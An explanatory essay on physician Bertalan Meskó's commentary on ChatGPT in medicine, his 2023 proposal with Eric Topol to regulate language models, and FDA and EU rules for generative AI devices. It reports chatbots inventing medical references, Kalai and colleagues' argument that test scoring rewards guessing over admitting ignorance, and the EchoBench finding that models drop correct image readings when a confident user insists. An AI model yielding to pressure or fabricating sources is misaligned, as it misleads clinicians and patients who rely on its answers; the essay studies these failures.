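# Bertalan Meskó on the risks and regulation of generative AI in medicine

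## Meskó's first warnings about ChatGPT in medicine, 2022 to mid-2023

Bertalan Meskó is a Hungarian physician with a PhD in genomics who writes and speaks as The Medical Futurist. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, he has argued that doctors and patients should learn to use it and similar systems, and that regulators should treat such systems differently from earlier medical AI. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to continue or answer what it is given. LLMs are one kind of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video.

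Meskó directs The Medical Futurist Institute in Budapest, which publishes research on digital health. He also runs a website that has, by its own count, over five million readers. The site's biography, *Dr. Bertalan Meskó*, lists a private professorship at Semmelweis, the Budapest medical school, and more than 900 keynote talks. His organisation sells keynotes, services to health companies and e-books under The Medical Futurist name, including the thirteen titles in *All The Books of The Medical Futurist*. The European Patent Office's profile, *Bertalan Meskó*, quotes him as saying that his generation's task is to learn to use the benefits of AI "without losing control".

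### Medical futures studies

Meskó wants the study of medicine's future to become its own research field. In *Beyond Prediction*, an interview with Hernandez (2026) for the publisher of the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), he defined medical futures studies as the use of established futures methods to explore where medicine and health care may go. Few people in medicine use these methods. In *Exploring the Need for Medical Futures Studies*, Meskó, Kristóf and colleagues found 59 relevant studies and counted eight methods in use in health care, out of more than 50 available.

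In horizon scanning, researchers gather material from many kinds of source and look for "weak signals", the early signs of a large change. In scenario analysis, they compare several plausible futures. Mesko, Kristóf and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Using Futures Methods in Health Care*, describe a Dutch project on housing for people with mental illness in Eindhoven. Its organisers combined two uncertainties, how much money would be available and how well residents would integrate socially, to get four scenarios. Community-based care with strong social support was the preferred scenario whatever the finances. In backcasting, planners describe a future they want, then work back to the steps that would lead there. One group did this for global health resilience by 2030 and produced 13 strategic plans.

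Meskó's commentary on ChatGPT from 2022 and 2023 uses none of these methods. In their guide, he and his colleagues complain that discussion of medicine's future often relies on the opinions of prominent individuals, and his commentary is closer to that than to a scenario study. It is an informed physician's reaction to a tool he had only just begun to use.

### Why a language model can produce a convincing falsehood

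Developers first train an LLM to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. When someone types a question, the program calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It usually gets a fact right if that fact appears thousands of times in the training text. The page number of a single journal article leaves hardly any trace, so the program produces an equally fluent answer with the right form but the wrong content. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for output that is fluent and confident but false or without a source.

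Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to such tests therefore train them to guess. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring.

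Better scoring may never remove the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that every LLM must hallucinate on some inputs, and research showing that the people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them. However, there is evidence that larger models carry a usable signal of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

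Meskó's own explanation at the time was less complete. On 18 January 2023 he took questions about ChatGPT on YouTube for more than an hour, and a marketing site reposted the automatic transcript under the title *Generate Your First Professional HealthCare AI PROJECT*. He described two stages of training, one on example conversations and one on feedback, but left out the long stage of text prediction that explains why ChatGPT makes things up. He still drew the right practical conclusion, that older medical chatbots usually listed references or further reading, whereas what ChatGPT gives "is just an answer".

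### Six uses and a prohibition

By then Meskó (2022) had already suggested uses for doctors in *6 Potential Medical Use Cases For ChatGPT*. He suggested that ChatGPT could summarise a patient's records from family history, symptoms and laboratory results. It could also summarise research papers, or list their keywords, for physicians who work in another field. It could write emails and other general texts, and answer broad questions such as what diabetes is, but it was weak on specifics. For example, it could explain an artificial pancreas but not advise on the technical details. A practice could use it to answer patients' routine questions and handle appointments. Finally, he suggested having fun with it to learn what it can and cannot do.

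Meskó revised the article in May 2024, and some of its wording clearly dates from that year. But he had already read out the same list of six uses in the January 2023 session.

Before listing uses for ChatGPT, Meskó says he would not use it "in any way that could potentially harm patients", such as finding a diagnosis, where a small error can be disastrous. This rule is hard to apply, because a summary of records that omits a drug allergy can hurt a patient as badly as a wrong diagnosis, and summarising records is the first use on his list. Among the ethical problems he named in January was a misleading summary with an error that a physician would find "very very hard" to spot. The permitted uses seem to differ from diagnosis in that the doctor has something to check the output against, such as the patient's records. But a doctor who checks a summary properly has to read the records, and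 so loses much of the time saved.

In that session he also pasted diagnostic cases into ChatGPT to show the audience its answers. It correctly identified one textbook patient's low blood sodium. On another case, which he had tried beforehand, it had named a similar but incorrect condition. On a multiple-choice question from a Google paper about a medical model, it chose B and gave reasons, but the paper's answer was D. Three cases are too few to judge its general accuracy, but they show how easy it was to find a confident wrong answer. Meskó called the technology "mind-blowing" several times but told a viewer who wanted to use it as a symptom checker to do so "very cautiously".

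### The insurance letter

The article's main example of a hallucination is a letter to a health insurer. American insurers often refuse to pay for a test until the doctor has justified it in writing, and doctors resent the hours this takes. ChatGPT wrote the letter to justify an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, for a patient with systemic sclerosis, an autoimmune disease that hardens the skin and can damage the heart and lungs. The letter cited three nonexistent articles on the benefits of the scan.

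Meskó does not say who asked for the letter, only that many commenters had noticed the fakes. The letter probably comes from a TikTok video by Clifford Stermer, a rheumatologist in Palm Beach, Florida, because the scan, the disease and the request for supporting literature in Stermer's prompt all match Meskó's account. The prompt appears in *This doctor is using a chatbot for prior authorizations*, from Doximity, a digital platform for doctors. However, the number of fake references differs, as Doximity mentions only one study, from 2000, that does not appear to exist. The American Hospital Association's *Will a Chatbot Be Just What the Doctor Ordered for Reimbursement Appeals?* (2023) dates the video to November 2022, while KevinMD's *Revolutionizing medicine* (2023) gives 13 December, with the year misprinted. December is more likely because ChatGPT was available for only one day of November.

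The error arises from how the model normally works. When a user asks for references, it produces the most likely text in that form, with surnames that often appear in the field, a title that fits the request, a journal and a year. ChatGPT had no internet connection at the time and did not check the result against a database of real papers. In *Beware ChatGPT Makes Up References*, a contributor to AUANews, the American Urological Association's newspaper, examined citations of this sort. The author names were real and often plausibly grouped, with German names on one paper and Chinese names on another. The journals were also real, and the volume numbers fitted the years. But the page numbers overlapped with other articles, and searching for the titles on Google or PubMed, the main index of medical papers, found nothing. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated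 Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) checked 115 references that ChatGPT had written for medical papers and found that 47% were fabricated.

The doctor therefore has to look up every cited title before sending the letter. If the doctor misses a fabricated one, the insurer's reviewer may catch it and reject the request, and the patient then waits longer for the scan. The example is a good one because the request itself was reasonable. Doctors do use echocardiograms to look for heart and lung complications in systemic sclerosis, and real papers would have supported the letter. The harm was hypothetical, since Stermer told Doximity that he had not yet sent such a letter in a real claim.

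Stermer's remedy was to give the chatbot the articles to cite and still check the letter. Contributors to an ethics forum in The Rheumatologist doubted this was worth the effort. They warned that what a doctor types into ChatGPT goes to the company's servers and is not confidential, so a careless prompt can breach HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They expected wording a safe prompt and editing the draft to take longer than writing the letter from scratch. They gave no timings, though, and a doctor who leaves out all patient details might well save time.

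Newer models handle requests of this kind better, as Meskó found in 2024, but false medical literature still reaches users in other ways. Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, describes how a team led by Almira Thunström at the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of an invented skin condition, bixonimania, which the major chatbots then treated as real. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* (2026) reports that three researchers in India cited the fake studies as genuine in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper.

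### Who has to check

In January 2023, Meskó said that whoever uses information from a chatbot, doctor or patient, must verify it and bears the responsibility. "You cannot tell anyone that it was the AI", he said. He saw no fundamental ethical difference between acting on a chatbot's answer and acting on a website or a billboard.

Meskó had raised the best objection to this himself, earlier in the same hour. A doctor could at least ask whether a website had medical editors and was regularly updated, but those checks did not work for a chatbot's answer. He also thought that people could never check the millions of answers ChatGPT was giving, and expected that in the end only other AI tools could. By his own account, then, people often cannot fulfil the duty to check. His defence was the shortage of doctors, which he put at five million worldwide, with at least a billion people receiving no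 care at all. He argued that information in need of checking is better than nothing. That must be right for some questions, but the people this information is meant to help have no doctor to check it.

In *What's Next For ChatGPT In Healthcare?*, a LinkedIn article from early 2023, Meskó gave doctors a larger role. He expected patients to soon bring them chatbot answers, as they had once brought Google results, and wrote that doctors would have to become "gatekeepers of reliable information". He also wrote that LLMs had no way to list their sources. This was fair for ChatGPT at the time but is now outdated, because there are chatbots that search the web and link to pages.

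### Chatbots as therapists

By April 2023, reports of people turning to ChatGPT for therapy were more and more common, according to Basile (2023) in *Can AI replace therapists?*. Some experts in the article thought AI could help sort new patients or reach the uninsured, while others thought its clearest limit was the lack of a human relationship.

The use of ChatGPT in mental health care came up in Meskó's live session of 27 April 2023. The surviving account, *The Medical Futurist Discusses ChatGPT and AI Adoption*, appeared two days later on the trade site HealthManagement.org. According to the article, ChatGPT gives users a warning that it does not replace a psychologist, and some enthusiasts see promise in it for milder conditions. It could speed up access to care in countries where mental health services are stretched, but it is in its infancy, and specialties built on human interaction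 are hard to automate. The article paraphrases Meskó without quoting him directly, so it is impossible to tell how much of this balance is his own.

He was more positive in recorded remarks from the same year. In the January session he asked ChatGPT for mental health advice for someone with "novelty seeking" behaviour. Its suggestions included setting limits and seeking professional help, and he called the answer "just extraordinary". The revised six-uses article goes further and describes chatbots as a possible "safe space" for therapeutic conversations, though that line may date from 2024. Neither passage covers what should happen when the user is in danger.

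### The JMIR viewpoint

On 22 June 2023 Meskó took this argument to an academic audience in *The ChatGPT (Generative Artificial Intelligence) Revolution Has Made Artificial Intelligence Approachable* (Meskó, 2023). Doctors had been slow to adopt AI, even though regulators had approved hundreds of medical applications. One reason, he argued, was limited access. Most approved tools did a single task, usually in radiology, cardiology or oncology, and only select physicians at a limited number of institutions could use them. ChatGPT was open to anyone and needed no technical training. It reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok. Meskó thought that using ChatGPT would probably change doctors' minds about AI, and he compared this effect with that of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had pushed them into remote care.

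The paper supports the part about access better than the part about medicine. Those 100 million users were the general public, and Meskó gives no figure for doctors. Many of his examples are office work, such as building a practice website, designing slides or drawing a logo. The most clinical example is the AI scribe, which records and transcribes a consultation, and he warned that general-purpose transcription tools could be risky in medical settings. He also suggested that physicians give ChatGPT hypothetical or anonymised cases and ask for possible diagnoses and treatments. This is hard to reconcile with his rule against using it to find a diagnosis, which he kept when he revised the article a year later. Perhaps he meant that ChatGPT could list possibilities for a doctor to consider but should not decide the diagnosis, but he did not draw that distinction.

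Meskó wrote that strict rules governed how medical AI could use patient data, but none covered generative tools made for a general audience. He warned that physicians who used these tools were "left alone with no guidance" on privacy or legal responsibility, and had no clinical guideline for bringing them into practice. However, HIPAA already bound American doctors whatever software they used, as the rheumatologists had pointed out, so on privacy they lacked only advice on how to apply existing law to a chatbot. The lack of clinical guidance was real, and Meskó did not expect device regulators to provide it soon. Asked in January whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, or its European counterparts would treat ChatGPT as one, he had answered "no way", at least for the next year or so. They were struggling to approve even AI tools backed by clinical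 trials.

He wanted medical schools to teach the use of generative AI, and medical associations to show doctors how to use it while respecting both evidence-based medicine and what he calls patient design, which means involving patients in healthcare decisions at the highest level. He gave policymakers the hardest job, which was to write rules both for the tools doctors already had and for later versions that might analyse images, video, sound and documents. In July 2023 he developed this demand into a call for a new regulatory category.

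## The July 2023 proposal to regulate language models in healthcare, and what became of it

Meskó made the proposal with Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research in California. In *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models* (2023), they argued that LLMs differ too much from the medical AI already on sale for the same rules to work. They wanted a global approach because companies release most LLMs worldwide, but they focused their argument on the FDA, which they saw as the leader in regulating new medical technology.

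### Device law before LLMs

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers the least risky products, such as dental floss. Their makers must register them, label them properly and follow good manufacturing practice. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as infusion pumps and many AI systems that read medical images, and adds special controls such as performance standards. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could badly injure them, such as pacemakers. Their makers must go through premarket approval, the strictest review.

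Most medical AI is in Class II and reaches the market through a 510(k) notification. The maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the comparison covers intended use, technology and performance testing. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, its maker can request a De Novo classification, and later products can use that device as their predicate.

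Meskó and Topol counted 521 AI devices on the FDA's list in April 2023, of which 392 were in radiology. About 96% had come through the 510(k) route, 18 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. Researchers had tested only a few of the devices in randomised trials. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, describe a further weakness, predicate creep. Each device may differ only slightly from its predicate, but after several rounds a product can have little in common with the one the FDA first examined closely. They warn that an LLM could win clearance by comparison with software that is not an LLM.

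There was no sign of this by June 2026. The list had grown to about 1,450 devices, but the Congressional Research Service found no generative AI device that the FDA appeared to have authorised. The closest was RecovryAI's app for patients, which received a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026. This speeds up the review but does not permit the app to be sold.

### What sets an LLM apart

Meskó and Topol list six differences between LLMs and earlier medical AI, some of which are weaker reasons for regulation than others. The computing power LLMs need, for example, is a poor guide to the danger to a patient. They also object that no health regulator covers tokenisation, the splitting of text into small units for the model to process, but they do not explain why one should.

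The breadth of LLMs is a much better reason. A regulator can test a program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan by running it on scans with known answers. An LLM accepts any question, and its answer varies with the wording and with what the user typed before. Meskó and Topol call this "real-time adaptation" and conclude that regulators must monitor LLMs continuously. The term is a little misleading, because the model behind a chatbot does not normally change during a conversation, and the earlier messages are just part of its input. Software that keeps adjusting its own parameters after approval is a separate problem, and the FDA had not authorised any by November 2024.

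The FDA has since taken a similar view of the breadth of generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises how the agency distinguished these devices in an August 2026 discussion paper, citing their open-ended inputs, variable outputs and ability to do several subtasks. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the practical consequence, which is that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual testing.

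Meskó and Topol also list regulatory challenges in a table. Several concern the privacy and ownership of patient records used in training, and whether a model's text infringes someone's intellectual property. Others concern how consistent, biased and explainable the output is. The rest concern patients' informed consent, the risk that clinicians lose skills by relying on AI, and who is responsible for mistakes. The FDA could deal with only some of these, because it judges whether devices are safe and effective and does not settle copyright disputes or malpractice suits.

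### Who answers for harm

On malpractice, Meskó and Topol ask whether the developer, the health professional or the institution is responsible when an AI recommendation harms a patient. They do not answer the question, although six months earlier Meskó had told his YouTube audience that whoever uses the information is responsible.

There are good reasons to reopen it. The trade site MedTech Dive, reporting on the FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting, described a test by Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, of a tool that drafts the summary of a scan report. A panel of radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts, and in 1% after a radiologist had edited them. Nina Kottler of the practice said it was very hard to tell a radiologist to be careful on every exam because of a 5% error rate. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, told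 the meeting that he did not believe a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that by October 2026 doctors' and hospitals' groups were asking the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The FDA can require a maker to prove that its device works and to fix faults. But whether an injured patient can also recover money from the doctor depends mostly on state law and the courts, so part of Meskó and Topol's question would remain open even if the FDA did everything the groups asked.

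### The moratorium and patient design

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Meskó and Topol rejected this. They agreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng that a moratorium could work only if governments imposed it, and that it would be "awful innovation policy" for governments to pause technologies they do not understand. They mention Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT that April, over privacy, as a sign that their concerns were serious. The block also shows that a government could act quickly against a product already in use. A pause on training would not have affected the models that worried Meskó and Topol, which were already reaching clinics.

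They wanted patients to have a say instead. They wrote that LLMs could become the first medical AI that regulators govern through patient design, but did not specify whether patients would sit on a committee, vote or take part in some other way.

The FDA has since consulted patients, but there is no sign that they decided anything. At the 2024 meeting, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano described asking an imaging centre for a copy of a mammogram without the AI applied and being told that it did not provide one. Cordovano welcomed the inclusion of patients' views but said patients were "at a complete disadvantage" because they did not know where AI was in use. The committee recommended telling patients how a generative AI device had contributed to their care. Patients also commented on the FDA's 2026 discussion paper.

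### One chest-pain question, two products

Whether device law applies depends on a product's intended use. Software is a device if, among other things, it is intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA explains in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the November meeting, that evidence of intended use includes the product's design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it, as well as the maker's claims.

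A man who has had pressure in his chest for twenty minutes might ask a general chatbot whether he should go to hospital. Its maker sells it as an assistant for writing, coding and everyday questions. The chatbot runs on a foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks, and the FDA does not generally regard such models as medical devices. The maker probably needs no FDA review, even if the chatbot tells the man that he has heartburn and can wait until morning.

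Another company licenses the same model and sells it as a triage app, which tells patients how urgently they need care. The man types the same words and gets the same answer. But the app gives a patient a recommendation based on his own symptoms, and the FDA says it regulates such software as a device. The company would have to work out the app's risk class, find a predicate or use one of the harder routes, and submit evidence that the app is safe and effective. The first company doesn't have to submit any evidence, although the man is in equal danger in both cases.

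If the company sold the app to emergency nurses, the answer would be less clear. Congress has excluded some software that advises professionals, provided they can review the basis of the advice. The FDA relaxed its guidance on such software in 2026. According to the National Law Review, the agency will not enforce device rules against a program that recommends one specific antibiotic to a clinician, if the program meets the other conditions. The agency also removed most of its earlier language on time-critical decisions, which could matter for chest pain.

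This is a problem for Meskó and Topol because they accept the intended-use test. They concede that regulators need to design rules for LLMs only if developers claim a medical purpose, or if someone builds or adapts the model for one. Yet two of their main worries are patients who arrive with ChatGPT's answers and users who mistake a confident hallucination for the truth. ChatGPT prompted their proposal, but it was a general product in 2023, so under the test they accept, the new rules would probably not have covered it.

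The FDA can consider a product's design and marketing as well as its disclaimer, so a disclaimer alone is not decisive. When a company promotes health features, as OpenAI has since done with ChatGPT Health, the agency has more evidence to consider.

### The five recommendations

Meskó and Topol's first request was a new regulatory category for LLMs, which could have its own tests and standards of evidence. The FDA had no special category for AI and fitted it into the three existing classes. No such category existed by late 2026. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency describes as neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. The paper suggests rating software on how far it directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

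In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), lawyers at Covington doubt that this amounts to a new regime and conclude that the FDA does not seem to intend a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. It is also unclear how the two scales relate to the three classes. Formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November and still planned to develop a policy.

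The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models but no category for medical LLMs. Ong and colleagues explain that the models themselves face substantial duties only if they count as high-risk or pose systemic risk. A product that uses an LLM for a medical purpose falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. If it is in class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes, or above, the AI Act also treats it as high-risk. The triage app would therefore be subject to both laws in Europe, and the general chatbot would again fall outside device law unless it had a clear medical purpose.

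Meskó and Topol asked for guidance on what happens when a company adds an LLM to a device that the FDA has already approved, and the agency has since provided a partial answer. In August 2025 it finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. This process suits planned improvements to a model better than the addition of a chatbot that gives the device a new purpose.

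Device makers also have little control over a model that belongs to someone else. In 2026 the FDA asked how they could detect and respond to changes in such a model, for example through contracts. It also suggested a voluntary file in which the model's developer could give the agency confidential information for use in reviews. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety. None of this is guidance yet, and little of it would help a hospital that wants to add an LLM to its own services.

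Meskó and Topol also asked for rules that anticipate sound and video, because a rule for text alone would soon be out of date. They were right about the technology, and the FDA's 2024 briefing defined generative AI to include images, audio and video. Device law applies according to a product's purpose, whatever kind of data it handles, so the risk of an outdated rule came mainly from their own first recommendation, a category built around language models.

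Meskó and Topol's fourth recommendation was a framework to separate LLMs trained on medical data from those trained for other purposes. The FDA instead distinguishes finished products by their intended use. Evidence in their own paper supports the FDA's approach. Google's work on Med-PaLM, a medical model, had reached 67.6% on US medical licensing questions, and GPT-4, a general model, then passed 85%. A rule based on training data could have regulated the stronger model less strictly. However, the FDA has not made its own distinction easy to apply. Covington points out that the 2026 discussion paper does not help developers tell which generative AI functions count as devices.

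The last recommendation was to regulate the companies that develop LLMs "instead of regulating every single LLM iteration". The idea is attractive because the FDA reviews a device at one point in time, while an LLM may change several times a year. Meskó and Topol modeled it on the FDA's Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program, which they described as if it were still running. The agency had ended the pilot in September 2022, more than nine months before their paper appeared. It announced the end of Pre-Cert in a bulletin that also gives the figure of 521 AI devices.

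Under Pre-Cert, the FDA would appraise a company's culture and its methods for building and monitoring software, then give its products a shorter review. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that only nine companies took part in the pilot, because federal paperwork law makes it harder to collect information from ten or more. The FDA could formally try the approach only on De Novo requests, which left few devices to test. It concluded that the scheme was not practical under current law, and that appraising a company could not replace a review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices.

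The FDA did see value in appraising companies, which might save reviewers from reading the same information about a firm's methods with every application. On its *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* page, the FDA says that fast-changing technologies could benefit from a new system, which would require Congress to change the law. By late 2026, the nearest substitutes were the change control plans and the discussion paper's question of whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards.

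### Rival proposals

Freyer and colleagues (2024), in *A future role for health applications of large language models*, put more weight on enforcing existing law. They agree that LLMs need new frameworks, but point out that applications with a medical purpose are already on the market despite unaddressed risks such as misdiagnosis. They argue that if regulators are afraid to act against large technology companies, harm to the public will eventually force them to, and the backlash could damage useful products too. In the chest-pain example, enforcement is the quickest remedy for an unapproved triage app, but it does much less about the general chatbot.

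Enforcement is also difficult when a product's purpose is unclear. Ong and colleagues judge that an AI scribe that writes clinical notes would not be a medical device in the United States, would probably be one in Britain and might be one in the EU. The FDA's 2024 briefing casts doubt on the US classification by pointing out that a summarising tool may hallucinate a diagnosis that nobody raised during the visit.

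Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt want broader risk management under EU law. At present, a maker defines the intended use, then identifies and monitors the risks of that use. They want makers to start from what the model can do and what people could reasonably be expected to ask of it. The maker of the triage app would then have to consider patients who ask it about drug doses. This addresses the breadth of a model's uses more directly than a new category would. But the list of foreseeable questions for an LLM may have no obvious end. Doctors have also long used drugs and devices for purposes that regulators never assessed.

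In 2024, David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel called for regulating clinical generative AI less like a device and more like a clinician. The FDA borrowed part of this idea in its August 2026 proposal, which includes a "competency assessment" that the agency says is inspired by how physicians train and qualify. A product would first be tested on benchmarks, and its maker would then confirm its performance in clinical conditions.

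The second step matters because exam results can overstate a model's clinical ability. Ong and colleagues cite a study by Hager and colleagues in which leading open-access LLMs of the time did worse than clinicians at diagnosing real cases and following treatment guidelines. There is also a legal difficulty, as Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

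*Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 335 US health professionals and researchers in early 2025. Two-thirds had no confidence in existing oversight, and 65% favoured regulation by professional associations and 29% by technology companies. The survey went to a hospital innovation centre's mailing list and only 1.46% of those invited replied, so the figures may not represent the profession.

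In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) are more concerned with what happens after a hospital starts using a model. They would monitor each capability, such as summarising, across all the tasks that depend on it. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one LLM to write discharge summaries, consultation notes and instructions for patients. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each, but too rarely in any one to raise an alarm. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the errors occur when the input is too long, so it can fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

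This is a practical way to handle the breadth that worried Meskó and Topol, and a hospital could start without waiting for a new law. But it requires expertise that Califf doubted any US health system had in 2024. Kellogg and colleagues propose automated checks, some run by other LLMs, with people reviewing flagged cases. They would still require clinical testing for high-risk devices, and separate monitoring for uses such as treatment recommendations that no clinician checks.

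## False answers, bias and the training of doctors, late 2023 to 2025

Four months after his proposal with Topol, Meskó wrote about the kind of model he had wanted new rules to anticipate. In *The Impact of Multimodal Large Language Models on Health Care's Future*, Meskó (2023) argued that multimodal models, which handle images, sound, video and documents as well as text, could become the "gateway" between health professionals and medical AI.

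Meskó noted that regulators had already approved single-purpose tools, each trained on one kind of data, while a doctor listens to the patient, reads the records, looks at the scan and interprets the blood tests. He expected a multimodal model to combine these sources and connect the separate programs. For example, it could take a finding from the radiology software, add it to the patient's record and match it with a treatment guideline, while the doctor asked questions in ordinary language.

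Meskó (2025) developed the second idea for general readers in *The Healthcare Vision of ChatGPT-4o and Multimodal LLMs*. He points out that a cardiologist usually cannot use the radiology department's AI, and that no single company can connect these systems because none has access to the others' data. It is unclear why a language model would escape this problem, since the hospital's suppliers would still have to give it access even if it could read every format. The article is dated June 2025 but treats GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as new, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2025.

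### The swollen knee

Meskó illustrated the 2023 paper with four invented scenarios. In one, a patient who had knee surgery a few days earlier has a swollen knee and a raised heart rate. The patient sends a photo and data from a wearable device and asks whether to worry. The model assesses the swelling as normal after surgery but flags the heart rate and the anxiety it detects in the patient's voice. It suggests talking to the physician and offers to make an appointment. The patient asks for a time next week, and the model finds one on Tuesday at ten.

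Many doctors would be uneasy about this. Swelling is common after knee surgery, but with a fast pulse it can also mean an infection or a blood clot, and a clot that reaches the lungs can kill. The model has to read the photo correctly, compare the heart rate with what is usual for this patient, and assess whether the pulse is due to anxiety or whether both signs have a more serious cause. It also has to check for fever, calf pain and shortness of breath, which a photo cannot show. In the scenario it checks for none of them and accepts a delay of several days. Meskó, who wrote the scene to show how a model could combine several kinds of data, does not comment on the delay. The model does tell the patient to keep monitoring the symptoms, but it could interpret every input correctly and still give dangerous advice about timing.

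Meskó acknowledged several obstacles. Developers would need large, well-labelled datasets covering every kind of input, and few existed. The approved single-purpose programs had been rigorously tested, but if a developer built them into a larger model, someone would have to show that they still worked as well. There was no adequate regulation. Medical records raised privacy problems, and privacy law differed between countries. Doctors could not see how a model reached its answer. Meskó then considered this transparency crucial for trust, though he later argued that doctors need not understand how a model reasons. Models could also learn the biases in their training data. Converting an image or a sound into tokens might lose detail, which would matter if the only sign of infection were a slight redness around a wound.

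### Three refusals in May 2024

When Meskó revised his article on six uses for ChatGPT in May 2024, he tested GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude by asking them to explain why organic food is better than chemotherapy for a patient with breast cancer. All three answered that there seemed to be no literature to support this, that chemotherapy was well established and that he should consult his oncologist. He called this "a HUGE improvement" over the invented references of 2022, but still told readers to double-check everything.

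However, the insurance letter rested on a sound claim, while the 2024 prompt contained a well-known falsehood. A model can learn to reject cancer myths and still invent a citation for a sensible claim, so repeating the letter test would have been a better comparison.

Chatbots can give three good answers and still have a high error rate. In February 2025, researchers put 250 health questions to five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, for an audit in BMJ Open. Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments* reports that they asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, much as Meskó had done, and that about 75% of the answers on cancer were unproblematic. If each answer independently has a 75% chance of being sound, three in a row will be sound about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Meskó's test shows that these models could reject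 this myth, but not how often they would.

A single run also cannot show whether a model would give the same answer again. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured how often clinical AI agents chose a different action when the prompt had not changed, and found rates from 2.5% to 23.7% across several models. A model may also change its answer when the user disagrees. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes a test, EchoBench, in which a confident user insisted on a wrong reading of a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. The models yielded most often to users who presented themselves as senior physicians, which is worrying in a tool for physicians.

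### How often models get medicine wrong

There is no single hallucination rate, because researchers count different things. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, half of the answers in the 2025 audit could plausibly have led a lay reader to ineffective treatment or to harm, and 20% were highly problematic. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. The researchers had worded the questions to push the models towards misinformation, and they accept that this may have overstated the problem. An answer could also be "problematic" without containing an invented fact, for example if it gave a fringe view too much weight.

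Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested how models handle a mistake in a medical record, a situation closer to a doctor's daily work. They inserted one made-up medical detail into otherwise standard cases. GPT-5 accepted the detail or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o, so a newer model is not always safer on a given measure.

Meskó had hopes for multimodal AI, and in 2023 he cited a Google study of 246 chest X-rays in which clinicians preferred the model's report to a radiologist's in up to 40.5% of cases. *HalluCXR* (2026) instead measured errors in models' outputs on chest X-rays. An automatic keyword check found hallucinations in 71.1% of GPT-5.1's outputs and 71.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Keyword matching is crude, but a second check, in which another LLM graded severity, found at least one error with direct clinical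 impact in 36% to 80% of outputs, depending on the model. Newer models have since been released and may do better.

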